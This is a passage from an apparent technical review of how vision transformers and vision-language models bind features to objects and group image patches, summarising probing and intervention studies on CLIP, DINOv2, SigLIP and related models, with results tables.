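Campbell and colleagues addressed this better in a second test, where they asked the models to describe scenes of 8 to 15 objects. They counted the "feature triplets" in each scene, which are sets of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form such a triplet, and a model that mixes up their features might report a yellow X. The models made more errors in scenes with more triplets, even when the number of objects was the same. People also checked pictures from image generators such as DALL-E 3 against the prompts and found the same trend.

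Splitting a picture also helped GPT-4v. In a puzzle with three pairs of objects, it named all the features correctly in 85% of cases when the pairs shared one image and in 100% when each pair had its own image. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Gemini Ultra 1.5 scored 100% either way.

Other errors in multi-object scenes have different causes. The same models miscounted, most often when all the objects looked identical. Identical objects have no features to mix up, so miscounting them is a failure to tell individuals apart, not a failure of feature binding as Huang and colleagues define it. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) likewise distinguishes giving an attribute to the wrong object from reporting an object that isn't there.

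Campbell and colleagues take binding errors, in which a model mixes up the features of different objects, as evidence that these models reuse the same features for different objects. A network with a separate code for every combination of features would not be expected to make these errors. Reusable features help a network handle combinations it has never seen, and binding errors would be a side effect.

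### Missing or not read out

Binding errors could mean that the vision transformer lost the information, or that later stages failed to use it. The summary token's low score in DINOv2 does not show which explanation is right, because most vision-language models use the patch vectors instead.

CLIP is a simpler case because it matches images with captions by comparing one vector for each. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested it on CLEVR images of two objects. For each image, CLIP had to choose between a correct caption, such as "red cube and blue sphere", and the same caption with the colours swapped. It chose correctly 56% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

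They then trained a linear probe for each shape to read its colour from the image vector alone. The probes were 96% accurate on combinations of colour and shape that were absent from their training data. The study gives a random baseline of 12%, for a guess among eight colours. But as in the six-scene example, knowing which features are present helps a lot, and someone who knew the two colours in the image could guess right about half the time. A more useful comparison is a version of CLIP that Koishigarina and colleagues trained only to recognise which features were present. It scored 66%, still far below the original CLIP.

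Koishigarina and colleagues left both of CLIP's encoders unchanged and trained a single matrix to transform the caption vectors before comparing them with the image vectors. Accuracy on CLEVR rose to 95%. Since the image vectors stayed the same, they must already have encoded which colour belonged to which shape. On SugarCrepe, a set of photographs with altered captions, the matrix raised accuracy on swapped captions from 62% to 74%. Much of CLIP's failure on these scenes therefore comes from how it compares images with text.

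This seems to conflict with the result for DINOv2's summary token, where a linear probe found almost no binding. But the models differ, and the DINOv2 scenes had 18 objects instead of two. The accuracy of CLIP's image probes also fell with more objects, from about 90% with two to around 60% in the most crowded scenes. Binding is apparently easy to read from a single vector when a scene has few objects, and gets harder to read as the number of objects grows.

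Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, tested the effect of crowding directly. They froze SigLIP, which, like CLIP, learns from images and captions, and changed only how a probe read it. Each drawing contained one small target, a circle or triangle in one of three colours, among 10 to 50 other objects. The probe had to identify the target's colour and shape. They then swapped the target's colour or shape with that of another object, which left the totals of each colour and shape unchanged, and counted a success only if the probe was right both before and after the swap. Guessing would succeed 2.8% of the time.

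| What the probe reads | Drawings | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP's own summary vector | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| Average of all patch vectors | 3.5% | 4.3% |
| Patch vectors chosen by learned attention | 93.5% | 17.0% |
| Patch vectors at the known location of the target | 99.3% | 33.0% |

All the probes were at least 99.6% accurate when the target appeared alone, so the summary vectors could represent its colour and shape. Averaging explains why crowding makes such a difference. If a change to the target alters M of the N patch vectors, the average changes by about M/N as much as those vectors do. SigLIP has 729 patches, so when four of them change, the average changes by roughly half a percent as much. Every other object in the scene also affects the average.

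For the photographs, the probe had to answer two questions about different objects of the same kind, such as the colour of the upper animal and of the lower one. Attention also helped here, but even a probe with the right location answered both questions correctly only a third of the time. Michalkiewicz and colleagues attribute much of this to noisy labels and to objects with several colours. That is plausible, but the representations of photographs may also lose some information.

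There is also evidence that the vision transformer contributes to the errors. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) examined the visual output of three vision-language models and found more errors where the vectors for different concepts interfered more with each other. This is consistent with the probe results, because a trained probe can separate information that a language model separates badly.

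### Location as the link between features

If a network links an object's features by storing them in the same place, changing the vectors there should change the network's output about that object. Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, using vision transformers they had fine-tuned to classify whether two drawn objects had the same colour and shape.

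CLIP and DINOv2 took two stages to judge whether two objects were the same. In the early layers, an object's patches mostly exchanged information with each other. From the middle layers on, they exchanged it with the other object and the background. During the early stage, colour and shape occupied separate directions in the patch vectors. Inserting the colour of an object from one image into an object in another could change the judgement from "different" to "same" without affecting shape. The models therefore use the features stored at each object's location.

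However, the task doesn't require binding. Two objects are the same exactly when the image contains only one colour and one shape, so a list of the image's features is enough to solve it. A harder version shows two pairs of objects and asks whether both pairs match or both differ, so the network has to track which features belong to which pair. CLIP and DINOv2 also reached at least 97% on this version, and the same interventions worked.

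Not every transformer developed the two stages. DINO lacked them on the harder task, and a network without pretraining stayed at chance on that task. The same network reached 94% when Lepori and colleagues added two terms to its training, one that rewarded separate codes for colour and shape and one that rewarded attention within objects first and between them later. The architecture can evidently learn this solution but does not always do so. Lepori and colleagues suspect that whether a model learns it depends on the amount of pretraining data.

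Vision-language models seem to use location in a similar way. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) studied Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model, on grids of coloured shapes. Given an image and a caption that described all but one of the objects, the model had to describe the remaining one. Just before it answered, its middle layers represented that object's location, and only later layers represented its colour and shape. The model apparently first works out a location and then looks up the features there.

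Assouel and colleagues tested this by altering the keys, the vectors that attention uses to select which patches to read. They calculated the average difference between the keys at two positions and used it to swap the position information of two objects without changing the image. When they asked for the colour of one object, the model named the colour of the other. This worked 93% to 99% of the time in the layers that look up features, depending on the pair of positions.

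The same mechanism accounts for part of the binding errors. When objects shared colours and shapes instead of varying, the model represented location more weakly, and its accuracy fell from 99% to 89% on a grid of nine objects and from 79% to 59% on a grid of 16. Assouel and colleagues then replaced the weak location signal with an average one from the varied scenes. This raised accuracy on the similar objects to 94% and 70%, closing about half the gap. In the recovered cases, the patch vectors must already have held the right features, and the model had retrieved features from the wrong location. The other half of the gap remains unexplained, and the study covers only one model.

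*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell et al., 2026) reports a similar fault in the related model Qwen2.5-VL. When the model searched for a target among 49 other objects, it attended mainly to objects that shared a colour or shape with the target. The researchers then trained one copy of the model to list each object's coordinates, colour and shape before answering, and a second copy to answer immediately. Both were nearly perfect on scenes with one target, but only the copy that listed the objects stayed accurate on scenes with several targets. More targets should make the search easier, so the copy that answered immediately had probably learned a shortcut.

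People seem to avoid binding errors by attending to objects one at a time, and the experiment shows that a generic model can learn to do the same without slots. The experiment is weaker evidence that the original model already had the information it needed, because training changed the model's weights and may have improved its representations as well as its search.

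## Which image patches belong to the same object

A vision transformer represents each object across many patch vectors, so researchers have looked for objects in the relations between those vectors. In particular, they have looked for the same-object signal, which is information about whether two patches lie on the same object.

Suppose a photograph shows two brown dogs side by side. Patches showing the left dog's head and tail belong to the same object, while patches showing the two dogs' heads belong to different objects, even though the heads look more alike. Huang and colleagues' measure of feature binding doesn't capture this distinction, because it doesn't depend on how many objects of a kind are present. A network could also group patches correctly without making it easy to read out which colour goes with which shape.

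Segmentation by category labels each patch with a category such as "dog", "grass" or "sky", so it separates dogs from grass but not one dog from another. Many pairs of patches in a photograph lie on things of different categories, and a network could correctly classify those pairs as belonging to different objects using category information alone.

### Object outlines in DINO

Interest in this signal grew out of a finding in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021). In DINO, a model trained on ImageNet photographs without the labels, the summary token's attention in the last layer followed the outlines of objects. Each patch in an attention layer has a query, a key and a value. The layer compares a patch's query with the keys of all the patches, and the better a key matches, the more of that key's corresponding value the layer passes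 on.

To measure how well DINO's attention outlines objects, Caron and colleagues kept the patches that together received 60% of the attention and compared that region with the true outlines in the PASCAL VOC photograph collection. The overlap (shared area divided by combined area) was 45.9% for DINO, 27.3% for a network of the same design trained on labels, and 22.0% for a random baseline. *Teaching Matters* (2022) later found comparable overlaps for MAE and two other models trained without labels, so the outlines are not unique to DINO. Caron and colleagues described their finding as semantic segmentation, which is fair because such a map can pick out the dogs in a photograph without telling them apart.

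Siméoni, Puy and colleagues (2021), in *Localizing Objects with Self-Supervised Transformers and no Labels*, compared the patches with one another instead. They linked two patches whenever the dot product of their keys in DINO's last layer was zero or more. They assumed that an object covers less of the image than the background, and that its patches resemble each other more than they resemble the background. A patch with few links is then likely to lie on an object. Their method starts from the patch with the fewest links, adds similar patches that also have few links, and draws a box around the connected region. On PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs, the box located an object correctly in 61.9% of images, compared with 45.8% for boxes based on the summary token's attention.

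TokenCut, a later method from *Self-Supervised Transformers for Unsupervised Object Discovery using Normalized Cut* (2022), divides the patches into foreground and background so that similar patches stay together. *Cut and Learn for Unsupervised Object Detection and Instance Segmentation* (2023) repeats this kind of cut to find several objects in an image, then trains an object detector on the results, also without human labels. All of these methods group similar patches, so they could easily merge two touching dogs into one object.

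Methods such as TokenCut use only part of the object information in the network. Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*, found that similarities between queries and between values outline objects as effectively as similarities between keys, and that useful attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) are spread across several layers. Combining these heads raised TokenCut's success rate by 3.6 to 12.4 points, depending on the dataset.

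Comparing patches by raw similarity can miss object information in their features. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026) reports that the newer DINOv2 and DINOv3 score far below the original DINO when TokenCut groups their patches. The paper attributes this to one set of directions in the patch features that holds most of the variation and so dominates the similarities. Shrinking those directions raised the overlap between the smallest DINOv2 model's grouping and the true object from 23.7% to 69.6% on one set of videos.

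### A trained probe for pairs of patches

Li and colleagues let a probe learn which comparison to make. They used ADE20K, a collection of photographs with outlines for individual objects, and divided each photograph into 1,369 patches. In each round of training, they drew 64 patches at random from every image and trained the probe on the pairs among them. With x and y for the two patch vectors, and σ for a function that turns any number into a probability, the probes were:

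- Linear: σ(w·x + w·y + b), which gives each patch a score and adds the two.
- Diagonal quadratic: σ(Σₖ wₖxₖyₖ + b), which multiplies each number in x by the number in the same place in y.
- Quadratic: σ(xᵀWy + b), which can multiply any number in x by any number in y. The matrix W is symmetric, so the order of the patches makes no difference.
- Pointwise: p·q, where p = softmax(Vx + c) and q = softmax(Vy + c). This probe first assigns each patch to a category, or to a particular object, and then checks whether the assignments agree.

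The full quadratic probe did best from the middle layers of DINOv2-Large onwards. Li and colleagues conclude that the signal has a quadratic form, like attention, which multiplies queries by keys. But the linear probe's failure is weak evidence about the network, because the task gave it little chance of success. If every patch on a cat has the vector x and every patch on a dog has the vector y, then before σ the probe gives a pair of cat patches 2w·x + b, a pair of dog patches 2w·y + b, and a mixed pair w·x + w·y + b. The mixed score is halfway between the other two, so the probe cannot rank both same-object pairs above the mixed one.

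The full quadratic probe beat the diagonal one, which suggests that information about shared objects isn't confined to a few separate dimensions of the vectors. It also beat the pointwise probe for categories, so it was probably using more than category. It beat the pointwise probe for individual objects too, although that probe's task was harder because it had to assign patches to ten numbered outputs with no natural order.

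The main comparison used the quadratic probe on several networks, all trained on photographs. The table shows each probe's gain over the 72.6% accuracy of always answering "different", and the fourth column shows the share of that baseline's error that the probe removed.

| Network | Best accuracy | Gain in points | Share of remaining error removed | Depth of best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7% | 14.1 | 51% | 100% |
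| DINOv2-Base | 87.5% | 14.9 | 54% | 82% |
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 17.6 | 64% | 78% |
| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8% | 16.2 | 59% | 77% |
| Supervised | 84.2% | 11.6 | 42% | 39% |
| CLIP | 82.9% | 10.3 | 38% | 65% |
| MAE | 76.3% | 3.7 | 14% | 13% |

For comparison, a much simpler rule calls two patches the same object when the distance between their embeddings is below a learned threshold. It reached 77.2%, which is above MAE's best score but 13 points below DINOv2-Large's.

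Li and colleagues take MAE's low score as evidence that the signal comes from particular kinds of training, because MAE has the same general architecture as the other networks. They suggest that DINO's training favours features that persist across views of the same object, while labels and captions supply object names. They did not test these explanations, and the networks also differ in their training data. MAE has done far better on other same-object tests, including two described below.

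DINOv2's lead may come partly from a difference in how the networks received the images. To give all the networks the same patches, Li and colleagues cut the images for the others into smaller pieces, such as 224 by 224 pixels for CLIP, so patches in different pieces could not exchange information. This difference doesn't explain why MAE scored so much lower than CLIP, because both received images in pieces.

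### Four red vehicles

The signal changes across the network's layers. Li and colleagues made an image with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat, then applied the trained probe at successive layers of DINOv2-Large. In early layers, the probe linked patches with similar surfaces, such as red ones. In middle layers, it increasingly linked patches of the same vehicle. In later layers, it linked patches across all the cars, as if they were one object.

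The late layers may lose the distinction between identical cars because they hold positions less precisely. Li and colleagues trained linear probes to read each patch's coordinates from its vector, and the error rose markedly at layer 21 of 24. They also proved that if two patches have identical pixels and the network receives no information about position, attention gives both the same output. The network therefore needs positions to tell identical cars apart. But the distinction may not be lost everywhere in the late layers, since *Objects as Addresses* found late attention heads that keep identical copies apart.

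Li and colleagues also looked for the signal without a probe. In an image of four identical cars, they subtracted the first car's patch vectors from the vectors of the matching patches on the other three cars. The differences formed three clusters, one for each of the other cars, so each car's patches seem to differ from the first car's in roughly the same way. They interpret this difference as a marker of object identity. Position information alone could produce the same clusters, though, because all the patches of a given car lie at the same offset from their matches on the first car.

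### Shuffling and adding the signal

If the network uses the same-object signal, its attention should depend on that signal. In middle layers of DINOv2-Large, the probe's score for two patches correlated with the attention between them in the next layer. The correlations were 0.16 and 0.20 in the two cases Li and colleagues highlight. These are weak, but attention has functions besides grouping patches.

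Li and colleagues then used the probe's matrix to pick out a "binding" part of each patch vector at layer 18 and shuffled these parts among the patches of an image. They retrained a simple segmentation model on the altered vectors and measured how much its predicted regions overlapped with the true ones. Overlap fell from 44.1% to 39.2% for segmentation by category and from 35.1% to 28.2% for segmentation into individual objects. DINO's own training loss, where lower is better, rose from 0.618 to 0.675.

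In the opposite test, they used the true outlines to replace each patch's binding part with the average for its object. Segmentation into individual objects improved to 37.0%. Segmentation by category fell slightly, to 43.6%, but it improved to 44.9% when they moved the binding parts only halfway to the average.

The larger loss for individual objects would be expected if the shuffled part carried information about which patches belong together. But shuffling any informative part of the vectors would probably do some harm. Shuffling an unrelated part of the same size would show how much of the loss is specific to this signal. Because people supplied the true outlines, the improvement shows that a segmentation model can use a cleaner signal, but not whether DINOv2 does.

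Li and colleagues say they have not established a causal link between the signal and performance on other tasks. They also acknowledge that their method assumes the probe can cleanly separate binding from other features, and that they tested only segmentation.

### How far the signal reaches

In a random sample of patch pairs, most of those that share an object lie near each other. A probe that linked only neighbouring patches could therefore score well on average while failing on distant parts of a large object. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) tested this by measuring how often the probe links two patches of one object at different distances from each other. The study used DINOv2-Large and DINOv3-Large and trained the probes on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs.

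The probability of a link fell with distance and then levelled off. Singal describes it with the formula

P(same | d) = a·exp(−d/λ) + c

where d is the distance in patches. The first term shrinks with distance, at a rate that depends on λ, and c is the level that remains at long range. For DINOv3 on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, the probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. The fit gave λ ≈ 5.5 and c ≈ 0.43, with an R² of 0.97. With this λ, the first term halves about every four patches. CLIP gave a similar curve, with λ ≈ 7.6 and c ≈ 0.42. MAE's signal was near chance, so there was no decay to measure.

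Object size made little difference at a given distance. On ADE20K, the probability for DINOv3 was 0.74 at every object size for pairs less than three patches apart, and between 0.52 and 0.58 for pairs 15 to 22 patches apart. The decay also appeared with three kinds of probe, ranging from a linear probe on the elementwise products of the two patches' representations to a small neural network. But the size of the decay varied a lot between probes, so the exact value of λ means little.

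The probe does worse on large objects, which contain more pairs of patches that are far apart. Its accuracy on same-object pairs fell from 97.5% for objects of two to four patches to 61.6% for objects of 64 patches or more. An object only eight patches wide and eight high can contain 64. Li and colleagues report an average accuracy of 90%, but accuracy evidently varies widely between pairs.

Singal also tested how the signal treats different kinds of pairs:

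- **Objects of the same category.** The probe was 12 to 13 points less accurate at separating two objects of one category than two objects of different categories. The gap stayed at about 13 points after matching for distance or for object size. On COCO it was 10.5 points, and it rose to 27.8 for objects smaller than 24 patches.
- **Parts and wholes.** The probe linked a patch on a part, such as the handle of a mug, to a patch on the rest of the mug as often as it linked two patches within the whole.
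- **Partly hidden objects.** Patches on partly hidden objects seemed easier to link, by 8 to 10 points, but such objects also tend to be larger and more central in ADE20K. After matching for size, the difference was 0.3 points in DINOv3 and −1.3 in DINOv2.

The probe may have learned to group patches into whole objects because it was trained on ADE20K labels, which mark the mug, including its handle, as one object. A probe trained on outlines of parts might separate the handle from the mug using the same patch vectors.

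### Do nearby patches simply look alike?

Neighbouring patches often share colour and texture, and their vectors tend to be similar. A probe that only measured similarity would therefore link nearby patches more often than distant ones, which is the pattern Singal found. Singal accepts this explanation for the pattern but argues that it does not account for two other results.

Singal argues that similarity between neighbours cannot explain c, the probability of about 0.43 that the probe links patches far apart on the same object. To support this argument, we also need to know how often the probe links equally distant patches on different objects. If that rate were also about 0.43, c would carry no information about objects. In DINOv2, c also fell from 0.53 in the earliest layer tested to near zero in the last, although Singal treats the results by depth as preliminary.

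Singal also argues from the gap between same-category and different-category objects. A classifier that thresholds the similarity of two vectors had a gap of 4.8 points in DINOv2 and 6.0 in DINOv3, less than half the gap of the trained probe. The probe must therefore use something besides overall similarity. But this extra information appears to be partly about category, so it is poor evidence that the network represents individual objects. A more accurate probe can also have a larger gap simply because it does better on the easy pairs.

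Better evidence comes from images in which the objects look alike. Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, trained quadratic probes on drawings of two identical blobs placed 5 to 12 pixels apart. Colour, texture and category cannot separate the blobs, and closeness is a poor guide when the gap is so small. They tested the probes on new drawings and on scrambled versions, with patches rotated or swapped so that the edges no longer joined up. Chance accuracy was about 50%.

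| Network | Intact blobs | Scrambled blobs |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 91.2% | 85.1% |
| DINOv2 | 98.7% | 87.2% |
| MAE | 99.0% | 87.3% |
| Supervised | 95.5% | 84.7% |
| CLIP | 91.3% | 81.3% |

Accuracy was 6 to 12 points higher when the edges joined up, so the patch vectors seem to reflect whether patches form a continuous outline. Some of that difference may instead arise because the probes were not trained on scrambled images. Accuracy on scrambled blobs was still high, which shows that the probes also relied heavily on other cues, probably including position.

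Tartaglini and Lepori also found attention heads, mostly in the first four layers, that attend more strongly between neighbouring patches when an edge continues from one to the other. These heads responded similarly to blobs, thin curves and photographed objects. Untrained networks had none beyond the first layer. Disabling the five most sensitive heads usually reduced the probes' accuracy more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones, though only at some layers. The researchers call this result preliminary.

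The objection therefore accounts for only part of the same-object signal. The networks encode whether edges continue from patch to patch, and *Objects as Addresses* still found a signal in photographs after matching pairs for category, distance and direction. But 90% accuracy can't be taken as a measure of how well DINOv2 represents whole objects, because much of that accuracy can come from patches being close together, looking alike or belonging to the same category.

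### Comparison with human grouping

People find some pairs of points harder to group than others. Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, showed 72 students COCO photographs marked with two dots and asked whether the dots lay on the same object. One dot was always at the centre of the image, and the other was at one of two distances from it, the larger about twice the smaller. The distances were the same for same-object and different-object pairs, so distance gave no clue to the answer. The analysis covered 255 photographs with four dot placements each, or 1,020 trials.

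The students were right 90% of the time and answered faster when the dots lay on one object. In those trials, they took longer when the dots were further apart. This is relevant to Singal's result because a decline with distance doesn't by itself mean that a system fails to represent whole objects. But the students' accuracy on same-object trials hardly fell, from 92% for close dots to 90% for distant ones.

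Adeli and colleagues then trained a small network on about 30,000 similar dot pairs to answer the same question from two patch vectors. They trained a second network to predict the students' average reaction time on each trial. Reaction times are noisy, and the correlation between one half of the students and the other was only 0.42. The last column of the table gives each model's correlation with the students as a share of 0.42.

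| Model | Training | Correct answers | Match with reaction times |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 transformer | No labels | 91.9% | 0.83 |
| DINOv2 transformer | No labels | 89.0% | 0.77 |
| DINOv3 convolutional network | Copied from a DINOv3 transformer | 86.7% | 0.76 |
| MAE transformer | No labels | 80.7% | 0.74 |
| DINO transformer | No labels | 76.5% | 0.71 |
| Transformer, larger ImageNet | Labels | 72.2% | 0.59 |
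| Transformer, standard ImageNet | Labels | 70.6% | 0.59 |
| Convolutional network, larger ImageNet | Labels | 67.4% | 0.56 |
| Convolutional network, standard ImageNet | Labels | 60.0% | 0.47 |

DINOv3 was about as accurate as the students. Its predictions also correlated with reaction times within each of the four placements (0.32 to 0.43), so the match did not come only from predicting faster answers for same-object trials. Even the weakest model had correlations of 0.20 to 0.33 within placements, so fairly simple visual properties may explain some of the variation in reaction times.

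Adeli and colleagues looked for what the better models had in common by measuring how well plain similarity to the central patch identified the other patches on its object. Across the nine models, this measure had a correlation of 0.95 with how well the models matched reaction times. However, the models also differ in many other ways, and several are closely related.

Adeli and colleagues found stronger evidence that similarities between patches matter by retraining the last block of the four models trained on labels. They trained the models to keep classifying ImageNet photographs while also matching the similarities between their patch vectors to those in DINOv3. Correct answers rose by about 8 to 18 points. The match with reaction times rose from 0.59 to 0.72 for one transformer and 0.70 for the other. Training the transformers to copy DINOv3's summary token instead left the match at 0.59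 and 0.58.

DINOv3's training includes a loss term that preserves similarities between patches, so its high score does not come purely from learning to match views of a photograph. But that term uses no object outlines, and DINOv2, which predates the term, still reached 89.0% accuracy.

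## Telling apart two objects of the same kind

Suppose a photograph shows two zebras, A and B, side by side. A network that tells them apart represents A's head and legs as parts of one animal and B's head as part of another.

Telling apart two objects of the same category is a stricter test than deciding whether any two patches belong to the same object, a task in which category and distance both help. *Objects as Addresses* measured how much these cues help. In its reconstruction of the test that Li and colleagues used, only 1.0% of the patch pairs came from two different objects of the same category. When the researchers drew pairs in the same way from PASCAL VOC photographs, knowing only whether two patches shared a category gave an AUC of 0.948. The AUC is the probability that a random same-object pair scores higher than a random different-object pair, so guessing gives 0.5.

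Testing only on objects of the same category removes category as a cue, but the distance between patches remains one. Geusen and Konukoglu (2026), in *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA*, trained a quadratic probe on pairs of patches from ADE20K photographs and scored it only on pairs from objects of the same category. The probe reached an AUC of 0.833 on DINOv2 and 0.871 on DINOv3. *Objects as Addresses* reports an AUC of 0.79 for closeness alone on similar pairs from COCO photographs. The figures are only roughly comparable because the photographs differ, but distance could explain most of the probes' performance.

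### Matched pairs

*Objects as Addresses* balanced the pairs by offset to remove the distance cue. For patches three rows and one column apart, for example, the test includes as many pairs with both patches on zebra A as pairs with one patch on zebra A and the other on zebra B.

They tested eight vision transformers, all trained on photographs: DINO, DINOv2, a version of DINOv2 with extra tokens called registers, DINOv3, MAE, CLIP, SigLIP and a supervised model. They trained no probe, and scored each pair with quantities that the networks already compute. With qᵢ for the query of patch i and kⱼ for the key of patch j, the attention that patch i pays to patch j is

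A(i, j) = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

where d is the length of the query. Queries and keys determine where a patch gets its information, while values determine what it gets.

The researchers compared pairs of patches by the similarity of their queries, keys, values or whole patch vectors, by the match between one patch's query and the other's key, and by the attention between the two patches. For each measure, they used 102 VOC photographs to choose the best layer and head, then tested that choice on 101 other VOC photographs and 1,414 from COCO. The table shows the AUC on the held-out VOC photographs, with the best query-key measure for each network in the last column.

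| Network | Whole patch vectors | Values | Best query-key measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 0.593 | 0.598 | 0.644 |
| DINOv2 | 0.563 | 0.636 | 0.795 |
| DINOv2 with registers | 0.584 | 0.605 | 0.791 |
| DINOv3 | 0.605 | 0.596 | 0.810 |
| MAE | 0.621 | 0.700 | 0.812 |
| CLIP | 0.627 | 0.648 | 0.779 |
| SigLIP | 0.550 | 0.581 | 0.737 |
| Supervised | 0.596 | 0.598 | 0.648 |

Across the VOC and COCO photographs, whole patch vectors scored between 0.55 and 0.63, and the best query-key measures scored between 0.62 and 0.81. The patch vectors must also contain the information that distinguishes the objects, because the network computes queries and keys from them, but the overall similarity between patch vectors mostly reflects other things. At the same heads, values were best at telling categories apart, so the two zebras have similar values but different queries and keys.

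MAE has the highest score in the table, although Li and colleagues found only a weak same-object signal in MAE. Its training evidently produces information about individual objects, at least in some heads.

The researchers used the outlines of objects to select those heads. In most of the networks, a few heads were much stronger than the rest, so the results show only that certain heads separate the two zebras. In the supervised model, no head stood out. For DINOv2, the procedure picked the same head, in layer 10 of 12, in all 1,000 random splits of the VOC photographs.

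### Attention addresses

A patch on zebra A's head and one on its leg may attend to the same parts of the image even if they don't attend to each other. The researchers therefore compared the two patches' full attention patterns, the weights that each patch gives to every patch in the image. In 14 of 16 comparisons, this separated individuals better than using the attention between the two patches. In DINOv2, it raised the AUC on VOC from 0.795 to 0.873.

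They summarised each pattern by its average location, which they call the attention address:

μᵢ = Σⱼ Ã(i, j) pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the row and column of patch j, and Ã is the attention rescaled to sum to one over the image patches. If half of a patch's attention is on column 2 and half is on column 6, its address is in column 4, even though none of its attention is there. The address also need not be the centre of the object.

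Two controls tested whether neighbouring patches have similar addresses simply because attention tends to stay nearby. In DINOv2, artificial attention that depended only on distance gave an AUC of 0.518, and attention patterns from another image gave 0.523, compared with 0.870 for the real addresses.

If the address belongs to an individual, parts of that individual that look different should share it. The researchers tested this in DINOv2 on 215 COCO photographs of several people. They compared same-person pairs, such as someone's head and torso, with different-person pairs, such as one person's head and another's torso at the same offset. The two-number address distinguished the two kinds of pair with an AUC of 0.935, compared with 0.651 for the similarity of whole 768-number patch vectors.

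In the reverse case, two different individuals look the same. The researchers tested this by pasting two copies of a zebra onto a photograph, using three zebras and three backgrounds. Each copy had its own address. When they moved one copy, its address in DINOv2 moved by 4.68 patches on average, while the other copy's moved by 0.98. In DINOv3, the figures were 4.61 and 1.22.

### How a query selects a region

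To explain how patches that look different come to share an address, the researchers looked for a spatial pattern in the keys of the selected DINOv2 head. They averaged the keys at each position over the 102 photographs, which removes most of what is particular to any one image. A quadratic function of the row r and column c described these averages well:

k̄(r, c) ≈ b₀ + r·b₁ + c·b₂ + r²·b₃ + c²·b₄ + rc·b₅

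Each b is a fixed vector of 64 numbers, the same length as a key. The function captured 91% of the variation between positions, compared with 67% for a function without the squared and mixed terms.

The score that a query gives a location through this pattern is, apart from a constant,

F(r, c) = αr + βc + γr² + δc² + εrc

where α = q·b₁, β = q·b₂, and so on. The constant makes no difference because it raises the score of every location equally. The researchers call the five remaining numbers the query's spatial request. Suppose that a query has β = 10, δ = −1 and zeros elsewhere. Its score is then 10c − c², or 25 − (c − 5)², which is highest at column 5 and falls off on both sides. The exponential in the attention formula turns this into a bell-shaped peak. Without the squared terms, a query could only favour one edge of the image.

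Real keys also depend on what the image shows. If eⱼ is the part of key j that the quadratic function misses, the full score is

qᵢ·kⱼ = constant + Fᵢ(rⱼ, cⱼ) + qᵢ·eⱼ

To measure how much the spatial part matters, the researchers calculated where each patch would attend if the last term were zero. This average location explained 62% of the variation in the real addresses. The request separated individuals with an AUC of 0.872 on VOC. The AUC fell to 0.517 in an untrained network and to 0.530 with requests from another image, so the separation depends on training and on the scene.

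The query explains how this head directs attention, but not how the network determines which patches belong to zebra A. A patch on A's leg can have a query that favours A's region only if earlier layers have added information about that region to the patch's representation.

### Editing the request

The researchers then changed the request to see whether attention would follow. In each of the 215 photographs, they took a patch on person A and gave its query the request of a patch on person B. If B is the matrix with b₁ to b₅ as its rows, B⁺ its pseudoinverse, and θ the request, the smallest change to the query that does this is

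Δq = B⁺(θ_B − θ_A)

For comparison, they also made random changes of the same size that did not alter the request. They measured the patch's attention to person B minus its attention to person A. In DINOv2, this difference rose from −0.50 to +0.22 after the swap, but only to −0.49 after the random changes.

Attention had to shift somewhat, because the request is by definition part of the attention score. It is more informative that the request alone predicted how far addresses moved, explaining 82% of the variation. The table gives results for the other networks. A negative number in the last column means the prediction was worse than always giving the average.

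| Network | AUC for body parts | Attention to B minus A, before | After the swap | Variation in movement explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 0.634 | −0.24 | +0.09 | 0.84 |
| DINOv2 | 0.942 | −0.50 | +0.22 | 0.82 |
| DINOv2 with registers | 0.949 | −0.50 | +0.36 | 0.89 |
| DINOv3 | 0.944 | −0.48 | +0.15 | 0.88 |
| MAE | 0.942 | −0.39 | +0.16 | 0.89 |
| CLIP | 0.895 | −0.54 | +0.31 | 0.71 |
| SigLIP | 0.840 | −0.20 | +0.13 | −0.21 |
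| Supervised | 0.658 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.06 |

In SigLIP, attention switched to person B, but the request didn't predict how far the address would move. The selected head sends about a third of each patch's attention to a single patch, which distorts the average. With the two most-attended patches in each image left out, the request explained 65% of the movement. In the supervised model, the selected head kept attending more to person A. However, the selected head varied across random divisions of the photographs, and the swap worked at the one selected most often.

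DINO is a different kind of exception, because the request predicted its attention very well but barely separated people (AUC 0.634). A head can therefore direct attention by location without telling individuals apart.

The edit also had a limited effect on the rest of the network. Two later DINOv2 heads that separate individuals shifted slightly towards person B but still favoured person A. The researchers conclude that the request controls where one head attends, not an identity that the whole network carries forward. They did not test whether the edit changes task performance.

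### Grouping whole objects

To test whether requests could separate the objects in a whole image, the researchers clustered patches with similar requests. They scored the clusters by FG-ARI, the adjusted Rand index calculated only on patches that show an object, where 1 is a perfect score. On 1,587 COCO photographs with at least two objects of one category, clustering by DINOv2's requests scored 0.615, compared with 0.289 for its final patch vectors and 0.325 for patch position alone. The requests therefore contain more than the position of each patch.

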